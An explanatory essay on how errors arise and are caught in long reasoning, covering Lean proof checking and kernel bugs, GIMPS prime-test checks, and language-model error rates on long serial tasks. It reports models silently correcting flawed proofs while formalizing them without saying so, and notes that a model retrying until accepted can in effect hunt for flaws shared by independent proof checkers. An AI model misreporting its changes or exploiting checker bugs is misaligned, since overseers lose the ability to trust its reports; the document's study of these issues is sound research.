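Formal statements get harder to check as they need more definitions. One theorem in OpenAI's release is that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, so a competent reader can check it quickly. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacked.

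Lean's developers provide a program called a comparator, which takes a trusted statement that somebody else wrote and checks that a project proves exactly that statement, using only permitted axioms. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the trusted statement was one line long and used only Mathlib.

### Extra assumptions

Lean lets a user leave a placeholder where a proof should be, or add a new axiom. Both are useful while a project is unfinished, but either can make a false statement provable. Lean can list the axioms that a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones, and Anthropic's build was set to fail if the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used any others.

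*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows why the list matters. It presents a tiny false proof that Lean 4.33.1 accepted. Lean's logic defined an operation on text, but the compiled version of that operation gave a different answer in an extreme case. The proof used both answers to derive a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

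Lean accepted the false proof only because it included an instruction to trust the compiled program, which added a fourth axiom to the list. The kernel was not at fault. Lean showed no error messages, but anyone who checked the list of axioms would have noticed the extra one. Lean's developers fixed the most urgent part within hours and the rest within five days.

### When the kernel itself is wrong

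A contradiction in Lean could come from its underlying theory or from a mistake in the program that implements it. Thomas Hales discusses the theory in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). In 1901 Bertrand Russell found that careless reasoning about sets leads to a contradiction, because the set of all sets that do not contain themselves would have to both contain itself and not contain itself. Lean uses *type theory*, which Russell introduced to prevent this. Every object has a type, and the rules do not allow anyone to write down Russell's set.

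Most mathematicians learn set theory rather than the type theory that Lean uses, and may wonder whether switching is safe. Hales points to a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner showed how to translate ordinary set theory into this kind of type theory. Werner also translated a version of the type theory back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore also produce one in the stronger set theory, which many mathematicians already study and trust. This gives Hales some reassurance that Lean's logic is as reliable as the mathematics people were already doing.

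The program that checks a proof can also be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with the help of AI. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number, halve it when it is even, triple it and add one when it is odd, and keep going, you always reach 1. The disproof had no placeholders for unproved steps, and Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, accepted it.

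*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), explains that the kernel had failed to make one of its checks. Three days after Kumar published the code, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers produced a fix an hour later. The fault was in the program, not in Lean's theory. A user could trigger it only by bypassing the part of Lean that normally prepares definitions for the kernel, so it is unlikely to have affected many ordinary proofs.

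A second checker, Chris Bailey's nanoda, should have caught the false proof. It checks Lean proofs but is written in a different programming language, and it did make the check that the kernel had missed. But the version Kumar used was a week old and had an unrelated bug, and an expression in the false proof got past both programs. Nanoda had already been fixed by the time anyone reported the bug in Lean.

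Independent checkers are supposed to have unrelated bugs, as these two did. If each program wrongly accepted one bad proof in a million, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only one in a trillion. That calculation assumes bad proofs arise by accident. A model that keeps trying until its proof is accepted is in effect searching for the few errors that both programs miss. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen a report of nanoda's bug.

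The same episode shows that independence still helps. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had carried over that part of the kernel's design, much as later table makers copied Vlacq's logarithms. After the July bug, a researcher at OpenAI used an AI system to search the official kernel for more faults and found several, all of which Nanoda caught. De Moura concludes that a second checker is still worth running, as long as both programs are up to date.

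Both the official kernel and nanoda accepted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents that wrote it were trying to formalize a known argument, so it is also far less likely that they stumbled on a flaw shared by the two programs.

### Whether the written proof matches the Lean proof

When Lean has checked a theorem, the theorem is proved, but the accompanying paper may still contain mistakes. This distinction underlies a dispute over OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that a smooth flow can break down in finite time when a suitable outside force acts on the fluid. It published a written proof and a formal one in Lean.

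In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), the mathematicians Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that the formal proof differs from the written one and therefore does not verify it. They accept that Lean shows the theorem to be correct and do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

They first gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true statement, that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but the wrong factorization gives −1. The model corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the original argument was right.

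Their first example from OpenAI's paper is a step that reverses a derivative. The function is a sum of waves whose frequencies k lie on a two-dimensional grid. Reversing the derivative means dividing each wave by a number that may be as small as a constant divided by 1 + |k|, which makes the high-frequency waves larger. To control m derivatives of the result, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the original function. The closest theorem in the Lean code uses m + 5, so it is weaker.

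The paper's version appears to be correct. The four extra derivatives make the waves shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)⁴, and the division removes one power, leaving 1/(1 + |k|)³. In two dimensions, the sum of such terms is finite whenever the power is above 2. The Lean proof also works, but it used a sum with a power of 4 and so needed one more derivative.

The second example is a bound used to show that two solutions are the same. The paper's bound depends only on the size of the difference between the two velocities, but the Lean version also depends on how quickly that difference varies from place to place. The written proof cites a theorem from the literature, while the Lean proof uses a simpler fact instead. The agents may have done this to avoid formalizing the theorem.

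These examples are easy to explain. A system that translates a proof succeeds when Lean accepts the result, and Lean does not compare the result with the original text. If the written argument has a gap, the system is more likely to succeed by finding a different argument. FormaTheoria's agents silently corrected mistakes in the same way.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every possible ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in all cases. That result concerns the worst possible texts. It doesn't show how often translations go wrong in practice, and neither do two harmless differences in one long paper. Bastounis and colleagues predict that OpenAI's related work on the Euler equations contains substantial mistranslations, based on preliminary checks.

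Their advice is still sound. A mathematician who wants to use a lemma from the paper should find out whether Lean has checked it as stated there. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture had the same limitation, because Hales and his colleagues did not claim to have verified their original text.

### Definitions that nobody has read

Guu's paper describes a case where the theorem itself is hard to read. *Moonshine* is an unexpected connection between the Monster, the largest sporadic group, and the j-function, which mathematicians use to classify elliptic curves. One sign of it is the equation 196,884 = 196,883 + 1. The first number is a coefficient of the j-function, and 196,883 is the dimension of the smallest space on which the Monster acts non-trivially.

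Guu's team proved in Lean that an algebraic structure called V♮ has the Monster as its group of symmetries and produces the j-function minus 744. The formal statement is only three lines long, but to understand it, a reader has to know how the code defines V♮, its symmetries, the j-function and the Monster. Those definitions are spread over two enormous projects, one on structures like V♮ and the other Axiom's classification of finite simple groups.

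The two projects also used different versions of Lean and represented one important object in different coordinates. Guu's team had to update the first project and then prove that the two representations were equivalent. Their theorem gives some support to Axiom's definition of the Monster, because the proof would probably have failed if either project had described the wrong group. This is weaker evidence than a complete reading of the definitions would be, since both projects draw on the same literature and could share a misunderstanding.

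Guu calls the danger *semantic debt*. People build new results on definitions that nobody has checked, the code keeps compiling, and users gradually lose track of what has really been proved. Checking the definitions once is not enough, because a later version of a library may change them.

Updating such large projects is also a lot of work. When Anthropic moved the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to newer versions of Lean and Mathlib, 26% of its 29,511 proof files changed, and 19% needed individual repairs. Lean can confirm afterward that every proof still works, but somebody has to check that the definitions still mean the same thing. Guu expects that mathematicians will have to rely on trusted maintainers for this, much as they have relied on authors and referees.

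### Which errors remain

Lean's kernel would have blocked most of the errors in the earlier cases. Kempe's two colour swaps, Walter's claim about closure and the sign error in OpenAI's withdrawn papers were all steps that did not follow, so no valid formal proof could have included them. Even if the agents formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem had made a mistake in one line out of a thousand, or 13,000 in all, the kernel would not have accepted any of them as proof.

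The errors that remain are mostly in the definitions, and their number depends on how many lines a person has to read. Well-tested software has errors in 0.1% to 0.3% of its lines. At that rate, the roughly 230 lines behind Gonthier's statement of the four colour theorem would contain less than one mistake on average, and the 5,600 lines behind Axiom's statement of the classification would contain between 6 and 17. The latter estimate is probably too high, because completing the proof would have exposed many of these mistakes, but a careful reader still has to look for definitions that are too broad.

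## Machines on long serial tasks: prime tests and language models

Lean's kernel checks every step of a proof, but most long calculations have no such checker. To test whether a very large number is prime, a computer may do tens of millions of multiplications in a row, and one hardware fault can make the answer wrong. Language models err far more often, partly because their earlier mistakes become part of their input. With checks along the way, both prime tests and language models have still completed chains of a million steps or more without an error.

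### How often a prime test goes wrong

The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS) is a volunteer project that has searched since 1996 for Mersenne primes, which are primes of the form 2^P − 1. Until 2018 it used the Lucas–Lehmer test. The computer starts with 4 and, at each step, squares the number, subtracts 2 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 2^P − 1. If P is an odd prime, the remainder after P − 2 steps is 0 exactly when 2^P − 1 is prime. For P = 7, the sequence is 4, 14, 67, 42, 111, 0, so 2^7 − 1 = 127 is prime.

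This is strictly serial reasoning, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. With P around 50 million, the test takes about 50 million squarings of numbers with up to 15 million digits. A wrong digit at any point changes every later result and makes the final remainder practically random, so the test would almost certainly miss a prime.

GIMPS's *Mathematics and Research Strategy* gives a historical error rate of about 1.5% for tests in which the program reported no serious error, and about 50% for tests in which it did. For a test of 50 million squarings, 1.5% is about one fault per 3.3 billion squarings. Shanks made roughly one lasting error per 100,000 digit steps, each of which took far less work than a squaring.

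To find the errors, GIMPS ran every test twice, usually about eight years apart. Each computer reported the last 64 binary digits of its final remainder, and if the two reports differed, the project repeated the test until two agreed. Random faults would almost never produce the same 64 digits twice, but a bug in the program could. Each run therefore began by shifting the starting number by a random number of binary places, so that the second run multiplied different digits from the first. This made the check more independent, as Ferguson's new formula did for π.

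### Checking a million squarings at once

Running every test twice doubled the computation, and an error could go undetected for eight years. In 2018 GIMPS switched to a test whose result can be checked with much less computation. Fermat's little theorem implies that if 2^P − 1 is prime, starting with 3 and squaring P times gives a number that leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 2^P − 1. Very rarely, a composite number also passes, so GIMPS confirms any success with Lucas–Lehmer tests on different software and hardware.

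The new test uses only squaring, with no subtraction, and squaring a product gives the same result as multiplying the squares. Robert Gerbicz used this fact to check many squarings together. Suppose the computer saves its result after every L squarings. Each saved number should equal the previous one squared L times, but checking them one by one would mean repeating the whole calculation. *On the Gerbicz error check* gives the algebra for a single combined check. The computer multiplies all the saved numbers except the last, then squares the product L times. The result should equal the product of all the saved numbers except the first.

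Squaring 3 repeatedly modulo 127 gives 9, 81, 84, 71, 88, 124 and 9. If L is 2, the saved numbers up to the sixth squaring are 3, 81, 71 and 124.

- The product of the first three leaves a remainder of 108, and squaring that twice gives 107 and then 19.
- The product of the last three also leaves 19, so the check passes.

Suppose a fault turns the 84 into 85. The next three results become 113, 69 and 62, and the saved numbers become 3, 81, 113 and 62. The first product, squared twice, now gives 73, but the second product is 50, so the check detects the fault.

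The check adds about 0.2% more work if the computer saves a number every 1,000 squarings and runs the check every million. Each million squarings then requires about 1,000 extra multiplications and 1,000 extra squarings. When a check fails, the computer can return to the last point that passed and redo at most a million squarings.

GIMPS now considers the results more than 99.999% reliable, which implies an error rate at least 1,500 times lower than before. The computer is checking its own work, which people do badly, but a random fault is very unlikely to change both products so that they match. The check doesn't catch a bug in the program or a volunteer who sends in a made-up result, so GIMPS still needed the second test.

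### A certificate instead of a second test

A method by Krzysztof Pietrzak removed that need in 2020. Suppose a volunteer claims that squaring x a total of T times gives y. The volunteer must also supply the halfway result, m. This splits the claim into two smaller ones, that x becomes m after T/2 squarings and that m becomes y after another T/2.

The checker combines the two claims using a random number r that the volunteer could not have known when supplying m. If both claims are true, squaring x^r · m a total of T/2 times must give m^r · y. If either is false, the combined claim is almost certainly false. Testing the combined claim takes only half as many squarings, and the checker can split it again in the same way.

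In the example with 127, six squarings turn 3 into 124, and the halfway result is 84. With r = 2, the checker calculates 3² · 84 = 121 and 84² · 124 = 41, both modulo 127. Squaring 121 three times gives 36, 26 and then 41, which matches the second value.

After seven splits, the checker has to do only 1/128 of the original squarings. This is consistent with GIMPS's figure that verifying such a proof is over 100 times faster than running a second test, the earlier way of checking a result. The checker also does not have to trust the volunteer or the volunteer's computer.

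Both methods depend on the simple algebra of repeated squaring. Most long tasks that people give to language models have nothing like it.

### A running sum for language models

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., September 2025) tested how long language models can carry out a simple procedure. The model received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn it got one word, looked up that word's number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied the method and the numbers, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

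If a model's error rate is the same at every step, raising its accuracy per step from 98% to 99% doubles the number of steps it has an even chance of completing, from 34 to 69. Raising it to 99.9% increases that number to about 690. Scores on a test of short questions can therefore nearly stop improving while the length of task a model can finish is still growing fast.

The models did worse than their first answers would suggest. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that drop, so the model's error rate must have risen after the first turn.

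Two possible reasons were the growing length of the text the model had to read and the mistakes in that text. To separate their effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

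The largest models that answered without reasoning first were almost perfect on turn 100 when their history contained no errors. The more errors the researchers put into the history, the more new errors these models made, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. Larger models were no less prone to it. Language models learn largely by predicting how a text continues, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

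Qwen3's *thinking* models, which write out their reasoning before answering, did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training, which rewards correct answers, may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. They also worked through each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Deleting the earlier turns helped the other models, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

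The researchers also gave thinking models many words at once and looked for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column shows the average error rate this implies if errors are independent.

| Model | Longest list | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

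These figures are from 2025, and newer models have replaced all four, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do. This version of the task is also not strictly serial, because a model can add the numbers in any order. In 2026 newer models completed formalizations with millions of lines of code, but Lean rejected their invalid steps, so those runs do not show how often the models make errors without a checker.

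### Losing count

A wrong total could come from a bad addition or from losing track of the total. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) measured several abilities separately over 400 steps, using Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, with thinking switched off. At each step the model received a record containing a code and two numbers. It had to number the record, copy the code in capitals and add the two numbers, or report that the code had appeared before.

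In 20 runs totalling 8,000 steps, the model never lost count. It made an error in copying or adding at about 0.4% to 0.5% of steps, with no clear rise as the runs went on. Its error rate at recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because the later steps were harder. By then, some codes repeated after 150 or 300 steps, and the model had more old codes to confuse with new ones. It did no worse in the second half on codes that repeated after five or 40 steps.

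Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. The model lost count in all 20 runs, and when the test was repeated on another computer, its count was wrong on 5,072 of 8,000 lines. The accuracy of its copying and adding hardly changed. A list of the codes already seen, which was meant to help, reduced the errors in recognising repeats but also made the model lose count in every run.

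Once the count was wrong, it usually stayed wrong. When Serval secretly added 10 to the count in the model's earlier answer, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When reminded of the true count before every later record, it returned to the right number within two steps. New starting values likewise corrected the wrong sum in de Prony's tables.

The reminder also helped when the irrelevant text was present. Over 200 steps, the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder and in none with it. Neutral text of the same length did not help, and a single reminder after the first error often failed or stopped working later. But Serval's program always had the true count. Most real tasks would require calculating the correct value first, and that calculation could also be wrong.

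### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues avoided the problem of a model's own history by never showing it to the model. Their paper, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes 2^n − 1 moves. Leading models in early 2025 usually managed five or six disks and, according to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), failed completely beyond about eight, which take 255 moves.

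Meyerson and colleagues completed the puzzle with 20 disks, or 1,048,575 moves, using a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1 mini. They made a separate request for every move. Each request contained the current position, the previous move and a rule. The rule was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place. The model replied with a move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next request.

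The model got about one move in 1,000 wrong, so a million moves would normally contain about 1,000 errors. The researchers therefore asked for each move several times and accepted the first answer to get three more votes than any other. In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same answer, which then wins with a probability of about (p/(1 − p))^k, where p is the probability that a vote is wrong and k is the required lead. The table shows the results for p = 0.001.

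| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Expected wrong moves | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,049 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1.05 | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 99.9% |

A task a thousand times longer would need a lead of only four for the same reliability. The cost of voting therefore grows slowly, but the run was still expensive for such a simple puzzle. Three votes per move already require over three million requests. The shortest reply in the first round had 256 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so the replies totaled roughly 800 million tokens or more. The researchers estimated that choosing this model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. A program of a few lines can solve the puzzle almost for free, so the run was useful only as a test of reliability.

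Voting on each move worked much better than voting on finished answers, which had helped only marginally in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task. If one request covers many moves, two replies agree only when every move matches, so the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per request.

The formula assumes that the votes are independent. This was nearly true, since two trial runs on 10,000 randomly chosen moves had no errors in common. But a few moves were much harder than the rest, and move 10,241 took 18 votes. The program listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In some replies, the model mistook the first disk in the list for the top one, so it tried to move disk 13 onto disk 14, although ten smaller disks lay on top of disk 14.

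The correct move won the vote partly by luck. The wrong replies chose the same illegal move, but some wrote disk 13 at the start of the new list and others at the end. The program counted these as different answers, which split the wrong votes. If every wrong reply had used the same format, the correct move would have taken longer to win, or might have lost.

The researchers also discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. About one in ten replies longer than roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 shorter ones. Discarding badly formatted replies reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

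The Tower of Hanoi is unusually easy to split into steps. The rule was known from the start, and applying it requires only the positions of the 20 disks and the previous move. The moves are about equally hard, and each has exactly one right answer, so a program can count votes by comparing text. A proof has none of these advantages. Its author has to find the steps, a step may depend on a lemma from hundreds of pages earlier, and the same step can be written correctly in many ways. Cognizant, whose researchers led the work, acknowledges that the method so far only carries out a known plan.

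In a first extension to multiplication, the same team let the model decide how to divide the problem. With enough votes, it got every product of two five-digit numbers right, and about 95% of the products of two six-digit numbers.

*LEAD* (2026), which used the same one-step method on the Tower of Hanoi and another puzzle, points out that showing the model only the current position prevents errors from building up through the context. But if a wrong position wins the vote, later requests contain nothing that would reveal the mistake.

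### Whether success falls at a constant rate

Most work by AI agents does not divide into a million equal steps. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures a task's length by how long a person takes to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and its half-life would be its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks, and would reach 99% success only on tasks of 52 seconds or less. Ord took the model's rough fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that long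 tasks consist of many smaller ones, all of which must succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

If agents fail at a constant rate, the 50% horizon should be 3.1 times the 80% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about four, and METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives ratios of four to six. Relative to their performance on long tasks, agents therefore did worse on short tasks than a constant rate implies.

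In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and accepted a new analysis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The analysis used the formula e^(−(t/s)^k) for the chance of completing a task of length t, where s sets the time scale and k determines how the failure rate changes during the task. The rate is constant if k = 1, rises if k is larger and falls if k is smaller. The best values of k for the models were around 0.6. With k = 0.6 and a half-life of one hour, an agent would succeed on 20% of four-hour tasks, compared with 6% if the failure rate were constant, but it would reach 99% success only on tasks of about three seconds or less.

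Another formula fits the data slightly better and makes the 99% horizon about 20 times longer, so Ord regards such horizons as deeply uncertain. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an explanation of METR's data without a failure rate. It treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's. Long tasks would then be harder in themselves, not just because they give more chances to make a mistake.

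A falling curve of success rate against task length can also mislead when it combines easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of four hours and half have one of 15 minutes, each with a constant failure rate. The average success rate would be 73% for 15-minute tasks and 36% for two-hour tasks, and nearly all the successes at two hours would come from the easier kind of task. Extrapolating from the 15-minute result with a single constant failure rate would predict only 8% at two hours, so someone who overlooked the mix might wrongly conclude that agents become more reliable as they work.

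Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Repeated attempts at the same task give more information. If the rate is constant, two attempts at the same half-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at an hour-long task. The chance that both half-hour attempts succeed should then equal the chance that the hour-long attempt succeeds, provided the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at both lengths. If the rate rises during a task, the hour-long attempt should succeed less often than the pair does.

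The test showed no sign of a falling rate for any model in METR's data. For the five best models in the earlier of two data releases, it suggested a rising rate. In the later release, three of five leading models showed the same pattern when Zhao compared attempts from different batches, but none of ten did when he used only tasks that people had been timed on. The test also assumes that a half-hour task is like the first half of an hour-long one. If difficulty for an AI agent grows faster than the time a person needs, the same pattern would appear even if the rate did not rise during a task.

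Experiments with simple repeated steps avoid most of these problems, because researchers can make a task longer without changing its steps. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested five models, including GPT-5, on tasks such as adding long numbers and replacing each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. They plotted 19 curves of accuracy against length, and a constant error rate fitted none of them. Accuracy stayed high for short strings and then collapsed, typically between 7 and 344 steps, depending on the model and the task.

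One formula that fits well multiplies the error rate per step by a small factor for every step added to the task. Suppose the rate is one in 1,000 for a one-step task and rises by 3% with each added step. The chance of a perfect answer is then 81% for 50 steps and 15% for 100, compared with 95% and 90% at a constant rate. Several other formulas fit about equally well, so the exact pattern is unclear from the data. It is also unclear whether errors build up during an answer or whether a longer problem makes every step harder from the start.

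A constant error rate is therefore a poor general assumption for a model that is continuing a long text it wrote itself. The assumption is much more accurate when every step starts afresh. Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per move barely changed as they added disks, apart from a few unusually hard moves.

### Comparing people and models

None of these step-by-step experiments included people. Sinha and colleagues contrast the models' growing error rate with people's tendency to improve with practice, but they did not test anyone on the running sum.

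METR's data come closest to a direct comparison, because people attempted many of the same tasks as the agents. People succeeded at about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would give 0.4%. Their value of k was about 0.37, compared with 0.6 for the models. People may be better at noticing and correcting their mistakes. But Ord pointed out that the human curve combines people of different abilities, which would make the combined success rate fall more slowly even if each person had a constant failure rate. METR also scored whole tasks, not individual steps.

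Comparisons between separate studies are even less certain. GPT-5's implied rate of one error in 9,800 additions is about ten times Shanks's rate, but Shanks had checked his work, and his steps were smaller. A fair test would give people and current models the same task, with thousands of dependent steps, and the same chances to check their work.

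## Does long reasoning of any kind need an outside check?

People or programs eventually found errors in all ten of these long pieces of work:

| Work | Length | Known errors | Effect | Time unnoticed | What exposed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vlacq's logarithms, 1628 | 100,000 logarithms | 6 that others copied | Wrong entries | Up to about 200 years | Comparison of many tables |
| Shanks's π, 1853 | About 460,000 digit steps | 4 or 5 | Fatal to the last 180 digits | Over 90 years | A calculation with another formula |
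| Delaunay's theory of the Moon, 1860–67 | 20 years' work | 101 corrections | Wrong terms, mostly small | Up to about 100 years | Rival theories, then a computer |
| Kempe's four colour proof, 1879 | 8 pages | 1 | Proof failed, theorem true | 11 years | A reader |
| Appel and Haken's four colour proof, 1976 | 535 pages | At least 16 after publication | Repairable | Up to about 8 years | Readers |
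| Classification of finite simple groups | About 15,000 pages | 34 noteworthy deviations, besides earlier gaps | Repairable | Up to 40 years | AI agents writing a formal proof |
| Voevodsky and Kapranov's theorem, about 1990 | One paper | 1 | Fatal | About 8 years | An argument that the theorem was false |
| Wiles's proof, 1993 | About 130 pages as published | 1 serious gap | Repairable | A few months | A referee |
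| Hales and Ferguson's proof, 1998 | 269 published pages, plus code | 1 gap, over 40 corrections | Repairable | About 10 years | Rewriting for a proof assistant |
| GIMPS prime tests | About 50 million squarings each | About 1.5% of tests | Fatal to that test | Usually about 8 years | A second run on shifted numbers |

Errors in the calculations usually made the final number wrong, but the theorem still held after all but one of the known errors in the proofs. Other people, other calculations or a program revealed almost all the errors. Hales and his colleagues found the gap in their own proof, but only while rewriting it in far more detail for a program to check.

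### Errors that nobody has looked for

Authors do catch some of their own mistakes, but the ones they catch before publication usually leave no record, so the known errors are mostly ones that rereading missed.

An error also becomes known only if somebody looks for it, and people mainly check famous or useful results. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) cites an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, and adds that most attract no attention. A paper may therefore have no known errors only because nobody has read it carefully.

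Estimates of how long errors take to find are also too short if they are based only on known errors, because errors that are still hidden have no discovery date. If half the errors in a set of old papers were found within ten years and the rest were still hidden after fifty, someone looking only at the known errors might conclude that every error is found within ten years.

For these reasons, the ten cases cannot show how often long reasoning goes wrong. They are better evidence of which kinds of errors survive and which kinds of checks find them.

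### Doubt about every check

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume gave an argument that does not depend on particular cases. The rules of arithmetic are certain, but people sometimes misapply them, so how far to trust a result depends on how reliable the reasoner has been. A long sum consists of many additions of two numbers. If each addition were certain, the total would be certain too. But nobody is certain of a very long sum, so even a single addition must carry a little doubt.

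Hume then applied the same argument to the checking itself. Suppose a mathematician's record justifies 95% confidence in a new proof. Judging that record also takes reasoning, which could be mistaken, and Hume thought this possibility must lower the confidence slightly. The judgment about that judgment could be mistaken too, and so on without end. If each review multiplied the confidence by 0.99, 64 reviews would bring it below 50%, and further reviews would bring it toward zero.

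One good reply to this is that an endless series of reductions need not reach zero. If the first review removes a tenth of the confidence, the second a hundredth of what is left, the third a thousandth, and so on, about 89% of the original confidence remains however many reviews follow. Another is that doubt about an estimate need not lower it. Someone who thinks it equally likely that 93% or 97% of their proofs are right should still be 95% confident in the next one.

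A review that finds nothing wrong is evidence that the proof is right. Suppose half of all proofs of some kind contain a serious error, and a reviewer catches 60% of those errors and never rejects a sound proof. A proof that passes one review then has a 71% chance of being sound, and one that also passes a second, independent review has an 86% chance. Hume observed that a mathematician grows more confident with each rereading, still more with the approval of friends, and most of all when scholars generally accept the proof.

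According to *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, a paper on the argument's reception, the philosopher David Stove called Hume's argument "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". Thomas Reid criticised it too, but agreed that nobody can defend reason by reason. De Pierris, in *Hume and Descartes on Skepticism with Regard to Demonstrative Reasoning*, considers the endless series of reviews less interesting than the doubt about deduction that comes before it. Hume did not expect anyone to give up all belief, because he thought people cannot follow such strained reflections for long, so nature stops the process.

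A more modest version of the argument does hold, which is that nobody can learn how reliable a piece of reasoning is from the reasoning alone. Long serial reasoning can succeed without a check, since more than 98% of the first runs of GIMPS's old prime tests were right. But GIMPS knows that about 1.5% of the tests were wrong, and which results to distrust, only because it ran each test twice.

Mathematicians are still often nearly certain that long proofs are correct. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs*, explain this as a combination of deduction, which goes from premises to conclusions, and abduction, which goes from conclusions back to whatever would best explain them. Belief in the whole proof can then jump to near certainty even though each step remains open to doubt. According to an abstract for a Santa Fe Institute talk, proofs ranging from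 Euclid's to fifty modern computer-assisted ones share a network structure that makes this possible.

The structure of an argument affects how reliable its conclusion is. A single chain of ten steps, each with a 5% chance of error, has a 60% chance of being sound. If two such chains lead to the same conclusion and their errors are independent, there is an 84% chance that at least one is sound. But the second chain supports the conclusion more than it supports the individual steps, as Walter's proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem showed.

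### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Engineers face the same problem in practice, since the parts that check a machine can fail too. In his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956), von Neumann asked how to build a dependable machine from parts that sometimes give the wrong output.

Without correction, errors build up until the output is worthless. A memory cell with a one-in-1,000 chance of flipping its stored value in each cycle has only a 57% chance of holding the correct value after 1,000 cycles, and that chance approaches 50% as the cycles continue.

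Von Neumann's first remedy was to run three copies of a machine and take the majority answer. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 3p²(1 − p), and the chance that all three are wrong is p³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability

3p² − 2p³

If three copies each make an error independently with probability p, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time for p = 10% and about 0.03% of the time for p = 1%. But voting raises the error rate if p is above one half. If each copy is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

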